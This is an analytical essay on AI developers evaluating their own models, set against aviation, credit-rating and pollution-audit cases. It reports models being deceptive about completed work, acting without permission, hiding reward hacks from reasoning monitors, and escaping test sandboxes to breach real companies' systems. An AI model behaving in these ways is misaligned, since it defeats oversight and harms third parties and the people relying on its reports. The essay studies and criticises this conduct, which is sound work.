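However, an outside evaluator embedded in the company could do the same work as an employee, although such arrangements are new and have so far been short. A company that can test early may also still do it badly. OpenAI tightened its monitoring and raised its alignment thresholds after the breach, although it could have done so earlier.

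Developers can also repair the problems they find by retraining the model, adding filters or restricting who uses it, while an outside evaluator can only report them. OpenAI credits new training methods with making GPT-6 Astra significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. But a company can also fix flaws that others discover, and OpenAI's programme for finding and repairing jailbreaks already uses outside testers as well as staff.

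When one team writes the tests and trains the model until it passes, there is also a risk that the model will learn to do well on those tests without becoming safer in general, much as a pupil can memorise past exam papers. An outsider's test that the training team has never seen helps protect against this.

### Secrets and scarce experts

Testing a model for weapons capabilities creates dangerous material. A thorough biological evaluation might produce a model that never refuses requests, a set of correct answers to questions about pathogens, and a list of ways around the safeguards. Each organisation that holds this material gives spies and thieves another target. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises companies to give assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and to protect training data and model weights.

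This is a serious argument for limiting the number of outside evaluators and holding them to high security standards. It is a weaker argument for having none, because some of the relevant secrets belong to governments. A company's biologists cannot easily judge whether a model has reproduced classified weapons research they are not allowed to see. The forum acknowledges that this may make outside assessment especially helpful in classified fields.

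Secrecy also weakens the evidence from outside tests. According to the forum, an assessor who wants to repeat a developer's test may need a nearly identical version of the model, along with the exact prompts and scoring rules, and this is "often difficult to achieve". OpenAI's account of elicitation implies that a poorly equipped tester will get scores that are too low. If a developer gives outsiders the minimum and then cites their low scores as reassurance, it is relying on a weakness it created in the test.

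The shortage of skilled outsiders is harder to answer in the short run. The forum reports that few organisations can assess models rigorously and securely, and that few experts combine skill at elicitation with deep knowledge of a field such as biology. Existing evaluators design their studies differently, and their results are difficult to compare without technical standards. If a law required a full outside evaluation of every frontier model next month, companies would have to wait or hire people who lacked the necessary skills. Poor outside evaluations could be worse than none if the public took them as a guarantee of safety.

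The present arrangement causes part of the shortage, though. Specialists have little reason to build an organisation around access that a company may withdraw, and the forum itself lists secure funding and accreditation among the field's needs. Developers are short of specialists too. The forum reports that when developers bring in outsiders to supplement their own staff, it is most often for specialist knowledge. While the shortage lasts, it is a reason to decide which models most need outside attention. The forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, and that one near or beyond a threshold might benefit from independent testing as well.

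### Governments and fixed tests

Some of the arguments for self-evaluation are arguments against the most obvious alternative, government. Public agencies generally pay less than AI companies and hire more slowly, and a legislature can spend years on a bill while developers release new models every few months. An agency may also come to serve the industry it oversees, especially if it depends on companies for information, technical advice and its officials' next jobs. Economists call this regulatory capture. Large companies can benefit from strict rules if smaller rivals cannot afford to comply, and Lehane asks for a federal framework that avoids "entrenching incumbents".

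It is hard to argue that governments lack the expertise to test AI models when staff at the AI Security Institute, a government body, broke the safeguards of a leading model. Government also does not have to do the testing, since nonprofit groups such as METR and Apollo already do some of it.

Capture is a more substantial worry, but an odd reason to prefer self-evaluation. People fear capture because it would leave companies in effect judging themselves, which they already do under self-evaluation. Capture does add the danger that the public might wrongly trust an agency's praise for a product, when it would know to discount the same praise from the company that made it.

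A related argument is that the science of evaluation is young, and required tests could keep its methods from improving, whereas a developer can change its own methods quickly. If a legislature had written the standard methods of 2023 into law, developers would still have to ask chatbots questions, even though the main dangers now come from models that act over many steps. Developers would also have a strong incentive to train models to pass. METR has already had to expand its set of tasks and switch testing software, and it then re-evaluated models under the new setup.

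But a law can require an outside check without prescribing the test. It could require the kind of reporting in OpenAI's proposals for evaluation standards, which would have evaluators state what claim a test supports, which system they tested, what budget and elicitation methods they used, and how they looked for problems such as reward hacking. Evaluators could still invent better tests. The freedom to change methods overnight also carries a risk, because a company that profits from good results can drop a test when it dislikes the result. When METR changed its setup, it announced the change, so readers could tell whether a new score reflected a better model or a different test.

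### Liability and reputation

Another argument for self-evaluation is that developers already face consequences for carelessness. A company whose model helped someone commit mass murder would face lawsuits and lose customers, and its executives would probably be forced out. It therefore has good reason to test carefully even if nobody requires it to. Going public could strengthen this incentive, since shareholders dislike scandals. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for expected stock market listings.

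Liability works best when accidents are fairly common, victims can show who was responsible, and the company can afford to compensate them. It works less well for the catastrophes that safety frameworks are meant to prevent. A court cannot collect more than a company has, so once damages exceed the company's assets, a worse catastrophe costs its owners nothing more. Victims might also struggle to prove that an attacker could not have succeeded without the model. A stock market listing can also encourage a company to take risks, because investors want new products as well as a clean record.

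A company's reputation suffers only if people find out what it has done. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, describes how slowly this can happen. In late July, the testing firm Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached systems during its tests. The four companies disclosed this separately, with Google last. Some of the delay may have been justified, for example to close security holes before making them public, but customers and investors could not react to the breaches until the companies disclosed them.

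OpenAI itself no longer seems content to let companies decide whether to make such disclosures. Lehane wants the law to require companies to notify an organisation promptly and in writing if a model has broken into its protected systems and altered or copied from them without permission. There would be little need for such a law if fear of embarrassment were enough to make companies disclose these incidents.

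### When developers acted on bad news

These arguments concern what developers can do or have reason to do. Three episodes from 2026 give some evidence of what they actually do when their own tests produce unfavorable results.

In the clearest case, OpenAI's internal tests delayed and narrowed the release of its Astra model. In August, the company could not rule out from those tests that the coming model had "critical" hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. It released the model in September as GPT-6 Astra, the first it had placed at its critical threshold for cybersecurity, and kept the most powerful hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI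 says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the launch of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The new model was better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it did worse than its predecessor on two measures of alignment. Zeff (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was more deceptive and was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done. It also pressed on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI gave up a more capable product weeks before its planned launch because of tests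 its own researchers had run, which is evidence that internal evaluation is not only for show.

The case is less informative about the worst risks. An agent that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and paying customers would soon have complained, so safety and commercial interest roughly aligned. A harder test would be a model that served its customers perfectly but slightly raised the chance of a biological attack on everyone else. The August delay comes closer to that, since the victims of a cyberattack are mostly not OpenAI's customers, but the company lost weeks rather than the product. OpenAI was also under outside pressure. The breach at Hugging Face had already happened, and Zeff places the September decision after a summer of reports about AI systems going rogue across the industry.

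Google's case involves candour more than restraint. In October, Dragan and Popa (2026) disclosed in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that the company had accidentally applied a penalty, meant to discourage shortcuts, to a model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty by not mentioning its shortcuts. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model went on mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

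This may be the best example of why self-evaluation is indispensable. An outside tester who read the finished model's reasoning would have found fewer mentions of cheating and might have thought the model more honest. Google could work out what had happened because it had the training records and a second run to compare. It then published an embarrassing mistake that other developers can learn from. But the numbers come from a small training run that was not part of any production model, so Google had no release to delay and little revenue to lose. The disclosure is evidence that the company will share an awkward technical finding, but it is weaker evidence of how Google would handle one that threatened a major launch.

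In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". An admission that goes against a company's interest deserves more weight than a reassurance, and this one is evidence that Anthropic's self-evaluation can produce unwelcome results. But a rating of "low" still let the company carry on, and METR's later review of the reasoning behind it was far from a simple endorsement. Axios reported that in the same month Anthropic was insisting its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Days later, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some of its work.

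Both companies may have been right, since their models and protections differed. Anthropic may have been better prepared, OpenAI may have been more cautious, or OpenAI may have had more to fix. Each company had judged itself by its own criteria, and outsiders had no good way to choose among these explanations.

### The decisions that went the other way

The public hears about a company's restraint mainly when the company announces it or a journalist uncovers it, and rarely hears when executives release a model despite staff's doubts. Suppose safety staff at one company had serious concerns about two models in a year, and the company held both back. At another company, staff had serious concerns about twenty models, and the company held back only two. The two companies' announcements would be identical, even though the second usually released models despite what its evaluations found.

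Cases like GPT-6.1 Astra therefore show that internal tests can stop a release, but not how often they do so when they should. More such announcements would not answer that question, because companies choose what to announce. Someone would have to read the internal records of the releases that went ahead, including any recorded objections.

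## What goes wrong when a developer judges its own model?

A developer can publish nothing false and still conclude that its model is safer than it is. Every evaluation involves choices about which dangers to test for, how hard to push the model, what score would be worrying and what to publish, and reasonable people could defend several answers to each. The staff who make these choices usually want the model to succeed, and their employer may already have a release date in mind. If they settle most of the close calls in the model's favour, the errors add up.

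Critics have looked for this bias in the companies' own documents. A series of security breaches during testing in 2026 provided more evidence of what internal checks had missed.

### Dangers that nobody tests for

A good result is reassuring only about the dangers someone thought to test for. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) set out what must be true for a low score to show that a model is safe. The testers must have thought of every important way the model could cause harm. Each stand-in task must be a necessary step towards the real harm, so that a model that fails the task could not cause that harm another way. The testers must also have got the model to perform at its full ability.

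Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to justify these assumptions when the risk is misuse, because specialists can search for the same routes a criminal would. They currently see no way to justify them for a model acting on its own, since it might find routes no human has considered. They want developers to publish their assumptions and outside experts to review them.

Most safety frameworks concentrate on familiar dangers, namely chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced hacking, and autonomous behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on whether they commit to looking for unknown risks. Eight scored 0% and the other four scored 10%. An early version of OpenAI's framework included a team effort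 to find new categories of risk, but the version they scored did not.

Companies can have honest reasons for leaving a danger out of their evaluations. Cohere, a Canadian developer, leaves out the danger of models acting autonomously or copying themselves because it considers the research immature. OpenAI closely tracks only dangers it can measure. Both positions are defensible, since a meaningless test helps nobody. But a danger that can't be measured will never cross a threshold, so it will never delay a release.

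### Low scores from weak tests

Elicitation is the next opportunity for error. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) collects cases in which a developer's score looked too low. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported 0.21 for its Sonnet 3.6 model and 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7. METR had already obtained 0.51 with Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. There may have been a good reason for the difference, but Anthropic did not give one.

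Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, allowing the model one attempt at each task. When it later recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72. Both figures were accurate, but the first measures how reliable the model is and the second what a persistent user could get out of it, which is usually more relevant to a dangerous ability. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, reasoning that someone could probably improve a 10% success rate a great deal. By 2025 it was giving models one attempt at AI research tasks.

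Stein-Perlman calls these examples "cherry-picked", because outsiders can see only a little of how companies elicit abilities. The examples show that large underestimates happen, but not how often. Stein-Perlman also describes a case in which Meta correctly concluded that its model lacked dangerous hacking abilities, but had tested it too weakly to show this. Tests of how a model behaves can also produce underestimates. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the worst behaviour found is typically only a lower bound on how badly the model could behave.

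The format of a test can matter as much as elicitation. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models find faults in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question. Its o3 model and the earlier o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

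The easier version may have had a ceiling on scores that hid o3's improvement. OpenAI stated which version it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out, so the choice was probably innocent, but it made a more capable model look no more dangerous than the old one.

### An illustration: how often would a test miss the danger?

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose that a model is dangerous if it can pass at least 50% of a certain kind of task, and that a new model truly passes 55%. The developer tests it on 40 tasks and will declare it below the danger line if it passes 19 or fewer. If each task is an independent trial with the same chance of success, *p*, the chance of missing the danger is the sum of the binomial probabilities of every score from 0 to 19:

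P(miss) = Σ (from *k* = 0 to 19) C(40, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(40 − *k*)

C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tasks out of 40. With full elicitation, *p* is 0.55 and the model passes 22 tasks on average. The sum is 0.213, so even a well-run test misses the danger about 21% of the time by chance.

If weak elicitation lowers the model's success rate by ten percentage points, to *p* = 0.45, the average score falls to 18 tasks. The sum rises to 0.684, so the test misses the danger about 68% of the time.

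A developer could also elicit the model's full ability but run the test three times, with fresh tasks each time, and report only the lowest score. Each run has a 0.787 chance of catching the danger. The chance that all three catch it is 0.787³, or about 0.487, so the lowest score falls below the line about 51% of the time.

Without meaning to cheat, careful staff could do the equivalent of reporting the lowest of three scores. They see an alarming score, suspect a fault in the test and run it again. If the second score is also alarming, they run it a third time. If they stop as soon as a score looks normal, they will miss the danger exactly as often as someone who deliberately reports the lowest of three.

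Changing the threshold has a similar effect. If the developer decides after a fully elicited test that the threshold should be 60%, it will clear the model at 23 passes or fewer, which happens about 68% of the time.

| How the developer tests the model | Chance of missing the danger |
|---|---|
| Full elicitation, one run | 21% |
| Full elicitation, lowest of three runs | 51% |
| Elicitation that costs ten points, one run | 68% |
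| Full elicitation, line moved to 60% afterwards | 68% |

A longer test would reduce errors due to chance but not those due to weak elicitation. With 400 tasks, a test with full elicitation would miss the danger only about 2% of the time, but one with elicitation weak enough to lower the model's score by ten points would miss it more than 97% of the time. Reporting the highest of three fully elicited scores would cut the misses to about 1% but cause many more false alarms about safe models.

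The formula doesn't depend on who runs the test. An independent evaluator whose limited access lowers the model's score by ten points will also miss the danger about 68% of the time. Independent evaluators have less reason to rerun alarming tests or move the threshold, but independence doesn't improve elicitation.

### Explaining why a score is safe

Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that companies did not explain why their results showed that a model was safe. OpenAI reported four tests of o3's biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did well on one and matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to give novices meaningful help with a biological threat, but did not explain why these scores meant that o3 could not already do so. Another OpenAI system, Deep Research, solved 70% of a set of professional-level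 hacking exercises. OpenAI did not consider this good enough to be dangerous, and did not say what score would be.

Reed and colleagues examined the problem more systematically, using STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin had helped to write. They assessed how chemical and biological tests were described in OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. For most tests, two of the researchers independently judged whether the report met each criterion. All three then settled any disagreements and invited the companies' safety teams to object before finalising the results.

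Seven of the 23 criteria in the comparison were not met, even partly, by any report. No report gave a sample question from a test, full details of the elicitation, or a concrete statement of what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. The last omission is the most serious, because if a company has not named the score that would worry it, readers cannot tell whether it weighed the result or explained it away.

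Readers also need something to compare a score with. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores on the same six tests, and the model beat the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of one test, and good answers on paper do not show that a model could guide a novice through real laboratory work. But readers who saw only Google DeepMind's comparison would not have known that the model had done well enough against experts to call for an explanation.

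These reports were among the most detailed available, so other companies' reports were probably worse. The study measured only how well the companies described their tests, and a company could run good tests but describe them badly. Companies also have good reason to leave out some details, since a sample question about weapons might help an attacker. But a developer can usually black out the dangerous part.

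Anthropic now answers part of Stein-Perlman's complaint in its risk reports. Stein-Perlman also doubted that test results would much affect companies' decisions, but OpenAI's delay of its Astra model in 2026 is a counterexample.

### Thresholds that move

A threshold should limit a company's freedom to explain away a bad result, but the company can usually change the threshold. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose hacking ability exceeded those thresholds. The final framework, published in August, omitted them. Stelling and colleagues do not show that xAI dropped the thresholds because of Grok 4. The company may instead have found that they were poorly chosen, but outsiders cannot tell without an explanation from xAI.

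Google DeepMind made a smaller change of the same kind. One of its thresholds had covered models that could greatly speed up AI research, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The next version referred only to "historical rates". Anthropic was more open in February 2026, when it withdrew its commitment to pause development even if its competitors did not. It published its reasons at length, so readers could assess them, but the change still weakened its commitments.

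Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported each score with quotations, and two other researchers reviewed the scores. The median framework scored 18%. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. A framework that combined the best provision from the twelve on each criterion would have scored 51%.

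| Part of risk management | Median score | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 28% |

The low scores for governance are hard to excuse, because other industries have long used risk officers and internal auditors, and some AI companies have started to do the same. Nine of the twelve frameworks scored 0% for having an executive in charge of risk. For risk analysis, by contrast, even the best provisions combined scored only 28%, which suggests that nobody, including outside evaluators, has yet worked out how to do it well.

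The study has limits, most of which its authors point out. They scored companies' public promises, but a company may behave well despite a vague framework or ignore a detailed one. They also deliberately set an ambitious standard for such a young industry. Rankings depend heavily on the criteria, and Meta scored 21% in this study but 5% from AI Lab Watch. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that the study scored.

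Later assessments have not been much more favourable. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published its *AI Safety Index* (2025) in December 2025. Its expert reviewers criticised a persistent gap between companies' frameworks and their practices. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that none of nine companies earned better than a C+ in the summer 2026 edition. Anthropic came first, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These grades combine judgements about many things, including governance and transparency, and do not measure how dangerous any model is.

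### Rivals and release dates

Competition affects evaluation partly through how developers define acceptable risk. Like OpenAI and Google, Meta and Anthropic have also judged their models against what rivals offer. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make an attack possible, and Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones.

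If every developer judges its model's risk against models that are already public, total risk can rise without any company having to defend the increase. Suppose that each of five developers allows itself to be slightly riskier than the riskiest of the others. Every release then makes the next one easier to justify. There are still sensible reasons to make the comparison. Holding a model back prevents little harm if another public model already gives criminals the same help, and the Frontier Model Forum has warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage.

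Testers who have to stop early to meet a release date will tend to report a score that is too low, because further elicitation mostly raises a model's score. Reed and colleagues note that developers sometimes test under significant time pressure. One of the STREAM criteria is that companies state how long staff had to interpret the results before release.

### What internal checks missed in 2026

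In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and breached Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company failed to stop them earlier. In late May, an internal team had seen agents communicating in ways they were not supposed to and reaching the internet without permission. On July 5, OpenAI opened a security incident after heavy agent activity caused an outage. Security staff closed the weaknesses they knew about, but the leaders responsible had not understood what the agents were doing, or that it was a problem of containment and alignment as well as ordinary security. Testing resumed, and by July 8 the agents were back on the internet.

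In between, on June 27, a monitoring tool gave OpenAI another warning when it detected suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had breached its systems. OpenAI connected the breach to its own models on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

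People at OpenAI had therefore seen important warning signs nearly two months before the company understood what was happening. This fits the hazard that Kroll and colleagues call poor risk perception. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signs could have led it to act sooner. Its investigation also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round restrictions, so the company may have strengthened the behaviour it later failed to contain.

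OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to examine its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day. By the next day, it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment.

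Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the incidents, nor had the two affected organisations that Anthropic was able to reach. Anthropic's privileged access did not help for about three months, because it did not look for incidents until a competitor's public failure prompted it to. Once it started looking, it found them within two days.

Anthropic's interpretation of the incidents was fairly reassuring. It considered them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", and noted that its newest model had stopped once it realised that its target was real. A stricter reader could argue the opposite from the same account, because in one incident Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it had reached a real system, but did not stop for that reason in any of them. To its credit, Anthropic published enough detail for readers to disagree with it, warned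 against drawing conclusions from three incidents, and was arranging a review by METR.

Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had also broken into another company's systems and changed them. Meta confirmed the breach on August 5, and its spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), OpenAI's models had reached the internet on their own through an unknown software flaw, whereas people had accidentally left Anthropic's and Meta's models connected.

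These incidents show how well companies contained and monitored their tests, but are weaker evidence of how well they interpret the scores, which other staff may do with more care. They also illustrate how familiarity with an activity can lead a company to overlook its dangers. Developers treated hacking evaluations as a way to measure a model's danger to the world, and paid too little attention to the danger of running the evaluations. Anthropic acknowledges that a test with only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk", and now wants test environments to be as secure as any other system in which its models run.

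### What companies choose to publish

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knew about the breaches only because the companies had chosen to reveal them. This was slightly too strong even in early August, because Hugging Face had announced its breach before OpenAI admitted responsibility, and Mann had relied on unnamed sources for the Meta story.

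A fourth company's case then strengthened their argument. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, again during tests run by Irregular. Google confirmed this on September 18, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it. In the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), TechSpot accused Google of keeping quiet "for months", but the delay was closer to seven weeks if counted from Irregular's warning in late July. Google had contacted the affected companies but had not told the public.

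Companies also choose which test results to publish. According to Stein-Perlman, Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and hacking risks but did not release the results. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model report, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. All twelve frameworks also scored 0% on a commitment to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression.

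Selective publication can mislead people even if every published result is accurate. In the illustration above, a company that ran three good tests and published only the most reassuring result would clear a dangerous model about half the time. Readers who carefully checked the published test would find nothing wrong with it.

### Would outsiders avoid these errors?

In 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, received a report on AI policy from a group of academics convened at his request. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) argues that third-party evaluation has greater scale, diversity and independence than evaluation by developers or their contractors.

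They use "scale" to mean that thousands of people are willing to look for risks in AI models, far more than any company employs. This is an advantage in finding ways around a public chatbot's safeguards. It matters less for tests that require dangerous biological material or a version of the model without safeguards, because few people should have access to either. Having many people may also matter less than it did in 2025, now that a company can search 141,006 test runs in two days, although searching old records is easier than inventing new attacks.

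Diversity among evaluators helps most directly with finding dangers that nobody tests for. Developers' staff tend to come from a few places and professions, and Bommasani and colleagues expect people with other backgrounds to notice harms that the staff would miss. An outsider who only repeats the developer's tests does little to find these harms.

Independence matters most after a model has been tested. An evaluator with no commercial or contractual ties to the developer has less reason to change a threshold, interpret an ambiguous score favorably or withhold a bad one. The California group wants companies to disclose how much time and access outside evaluators had, whether the company paid them, and whether it restricted what they could reveal. Without this information, the public may mistake a brief outside test for a thorough one.

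None of the three advantages guarantees good elicitation, and the breaches show that involving another organisation can create new problems. Irregular worked for the companies whose models it tested, so Bommasani and colleagues would probably call it a second-party contractor. Its mistakes are therefore not a fair test of independent evaluation, but a weakness in one firm's testing did affect several developers at once. A source told Sabin that the companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own idea of how the tests would run.

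## What do other industries show about self-checking and paid auditors?

Many industries rely on checkers who are paid by the companies they check, as Irregular is, and some let a manufacturer's own employees do part of a regulator's work. These industries have a much longer record than the AI industry, so they offer better evidence about what keeps checkers honest.

Most of that evidence comes from investigations of failures. As Perrow noted of disasters, few people study similar organisations where nothing went wrong. A randomised experiment on pollution auditors in India avoids this problem, so it deserves the most weight.

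### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of every new airliner. Because its staff is limited, it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf. Boeing paid these "authorized representatives", but they had a duty to act for the FAA. This resembles self-evaluation in AI, except that a regulator is involved.

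Delegation is not inherently reckless. The FAA has used it for more than 50 years, regulators elsewhere use it too, and American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. But two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing had let MCAS act on a single sensor's reading, and few pilots knew it existed.

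The FAA meant to delegate routine matters and handle anything novel or safety-critical itself. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

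Because new features drew closer scrutiny, Boeing also had a reason to make them sound old. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Staff planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, and an authorized representative agreed. Kroll and colleagues recount that Boeing also told regulators the software's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for the airliner, although the two versions differed in important ways.

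Boeing's staff knew several things that the FAA did not:

- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
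- In 2015 and 2016, authorized representatives raised concerns inside Boeing about MCAS's reliance on one sensor and about what would happen if it activated repeatedly. Both problems contributed to the crashes. Boeing did not properly address them, and the FAA did not hear of the 2016 concerns.
- In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Within hours, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

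The case partly supports the argument that insiders make the best evaluators, because Boeing employees identified the main dangers more than two years before anyone died. But what they knew did not reach anyone who was both able and willing to act on it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorized representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Much of the silence was also legal. For example, no rule required Boeing to share the simulator result.

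Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and its language is severe, but the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reached compatible conclusions in 2021. It found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that its representatives were independent enough. An auditor who checked only whether everyone had followed the procedure might therefore have reported no problem. Anthropic's annual review of "procedural compliance" has the same limit.

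### What Congress changed

The U.S. Congress' *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* of 2020 kept delegation, so manufacturers such as Boeing still pay the people who check their designs, but they have less control over who those people are and what the FAA is told. Manufacturers now have to disclose safety-critical information. Under the U.S. Code, the FAA has to approve each employee whom a manufacturer selects for this work from January 2022 onwards. It also has to appoint safety advisors who keep in touch with these employees, as AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"* reported. The act makes it unlawful to put undue pressure on them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. Congress also repealed a provision that told the FAA to "delegate fully" the functions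 in a manufacturer's procedures manual.

The FAA has been more cautious with another kind of approval, the final check that each finished plane is safe to fly. It stopped Boeing from doing this check for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA did the checks in alternate weeks. Their findings were similar, so in July 2026 the FAA agreed to let Boeing do the checks again, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026). Boeing had to earn back its authority by matching an independent check, which is a better basis for delegation than trust. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing results, so their agreement is weaker evidence of how Boeing's staff will behave once the comparison stops.

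### Credit ratings before 2008

Unlike an authorized representative, who works for the company that made the product, a credit-rating agency is a separate business. But before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued debt typically chose and paid the agencies that rated it, so an agency that gave generous ratings could expect more work.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that suggest credit rating agencies' business interests affected their ratings. Griffin and Tang examined how one agency rated collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans and other debts. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the difference between the teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid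 by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

Neither study was an experiment, and two agencies may disagree for other reasons. The comparison inside a single agency is less open to this objection, since both teams worked for the same employer. Later reforms limited the other services agencies could sell to their clients, and a 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general required payment upfront. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform, in ratings or elsewhere, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

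### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested such a reform in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to commission a yearly audit. Auditors visit in three seasons, measure pollution and send a report to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

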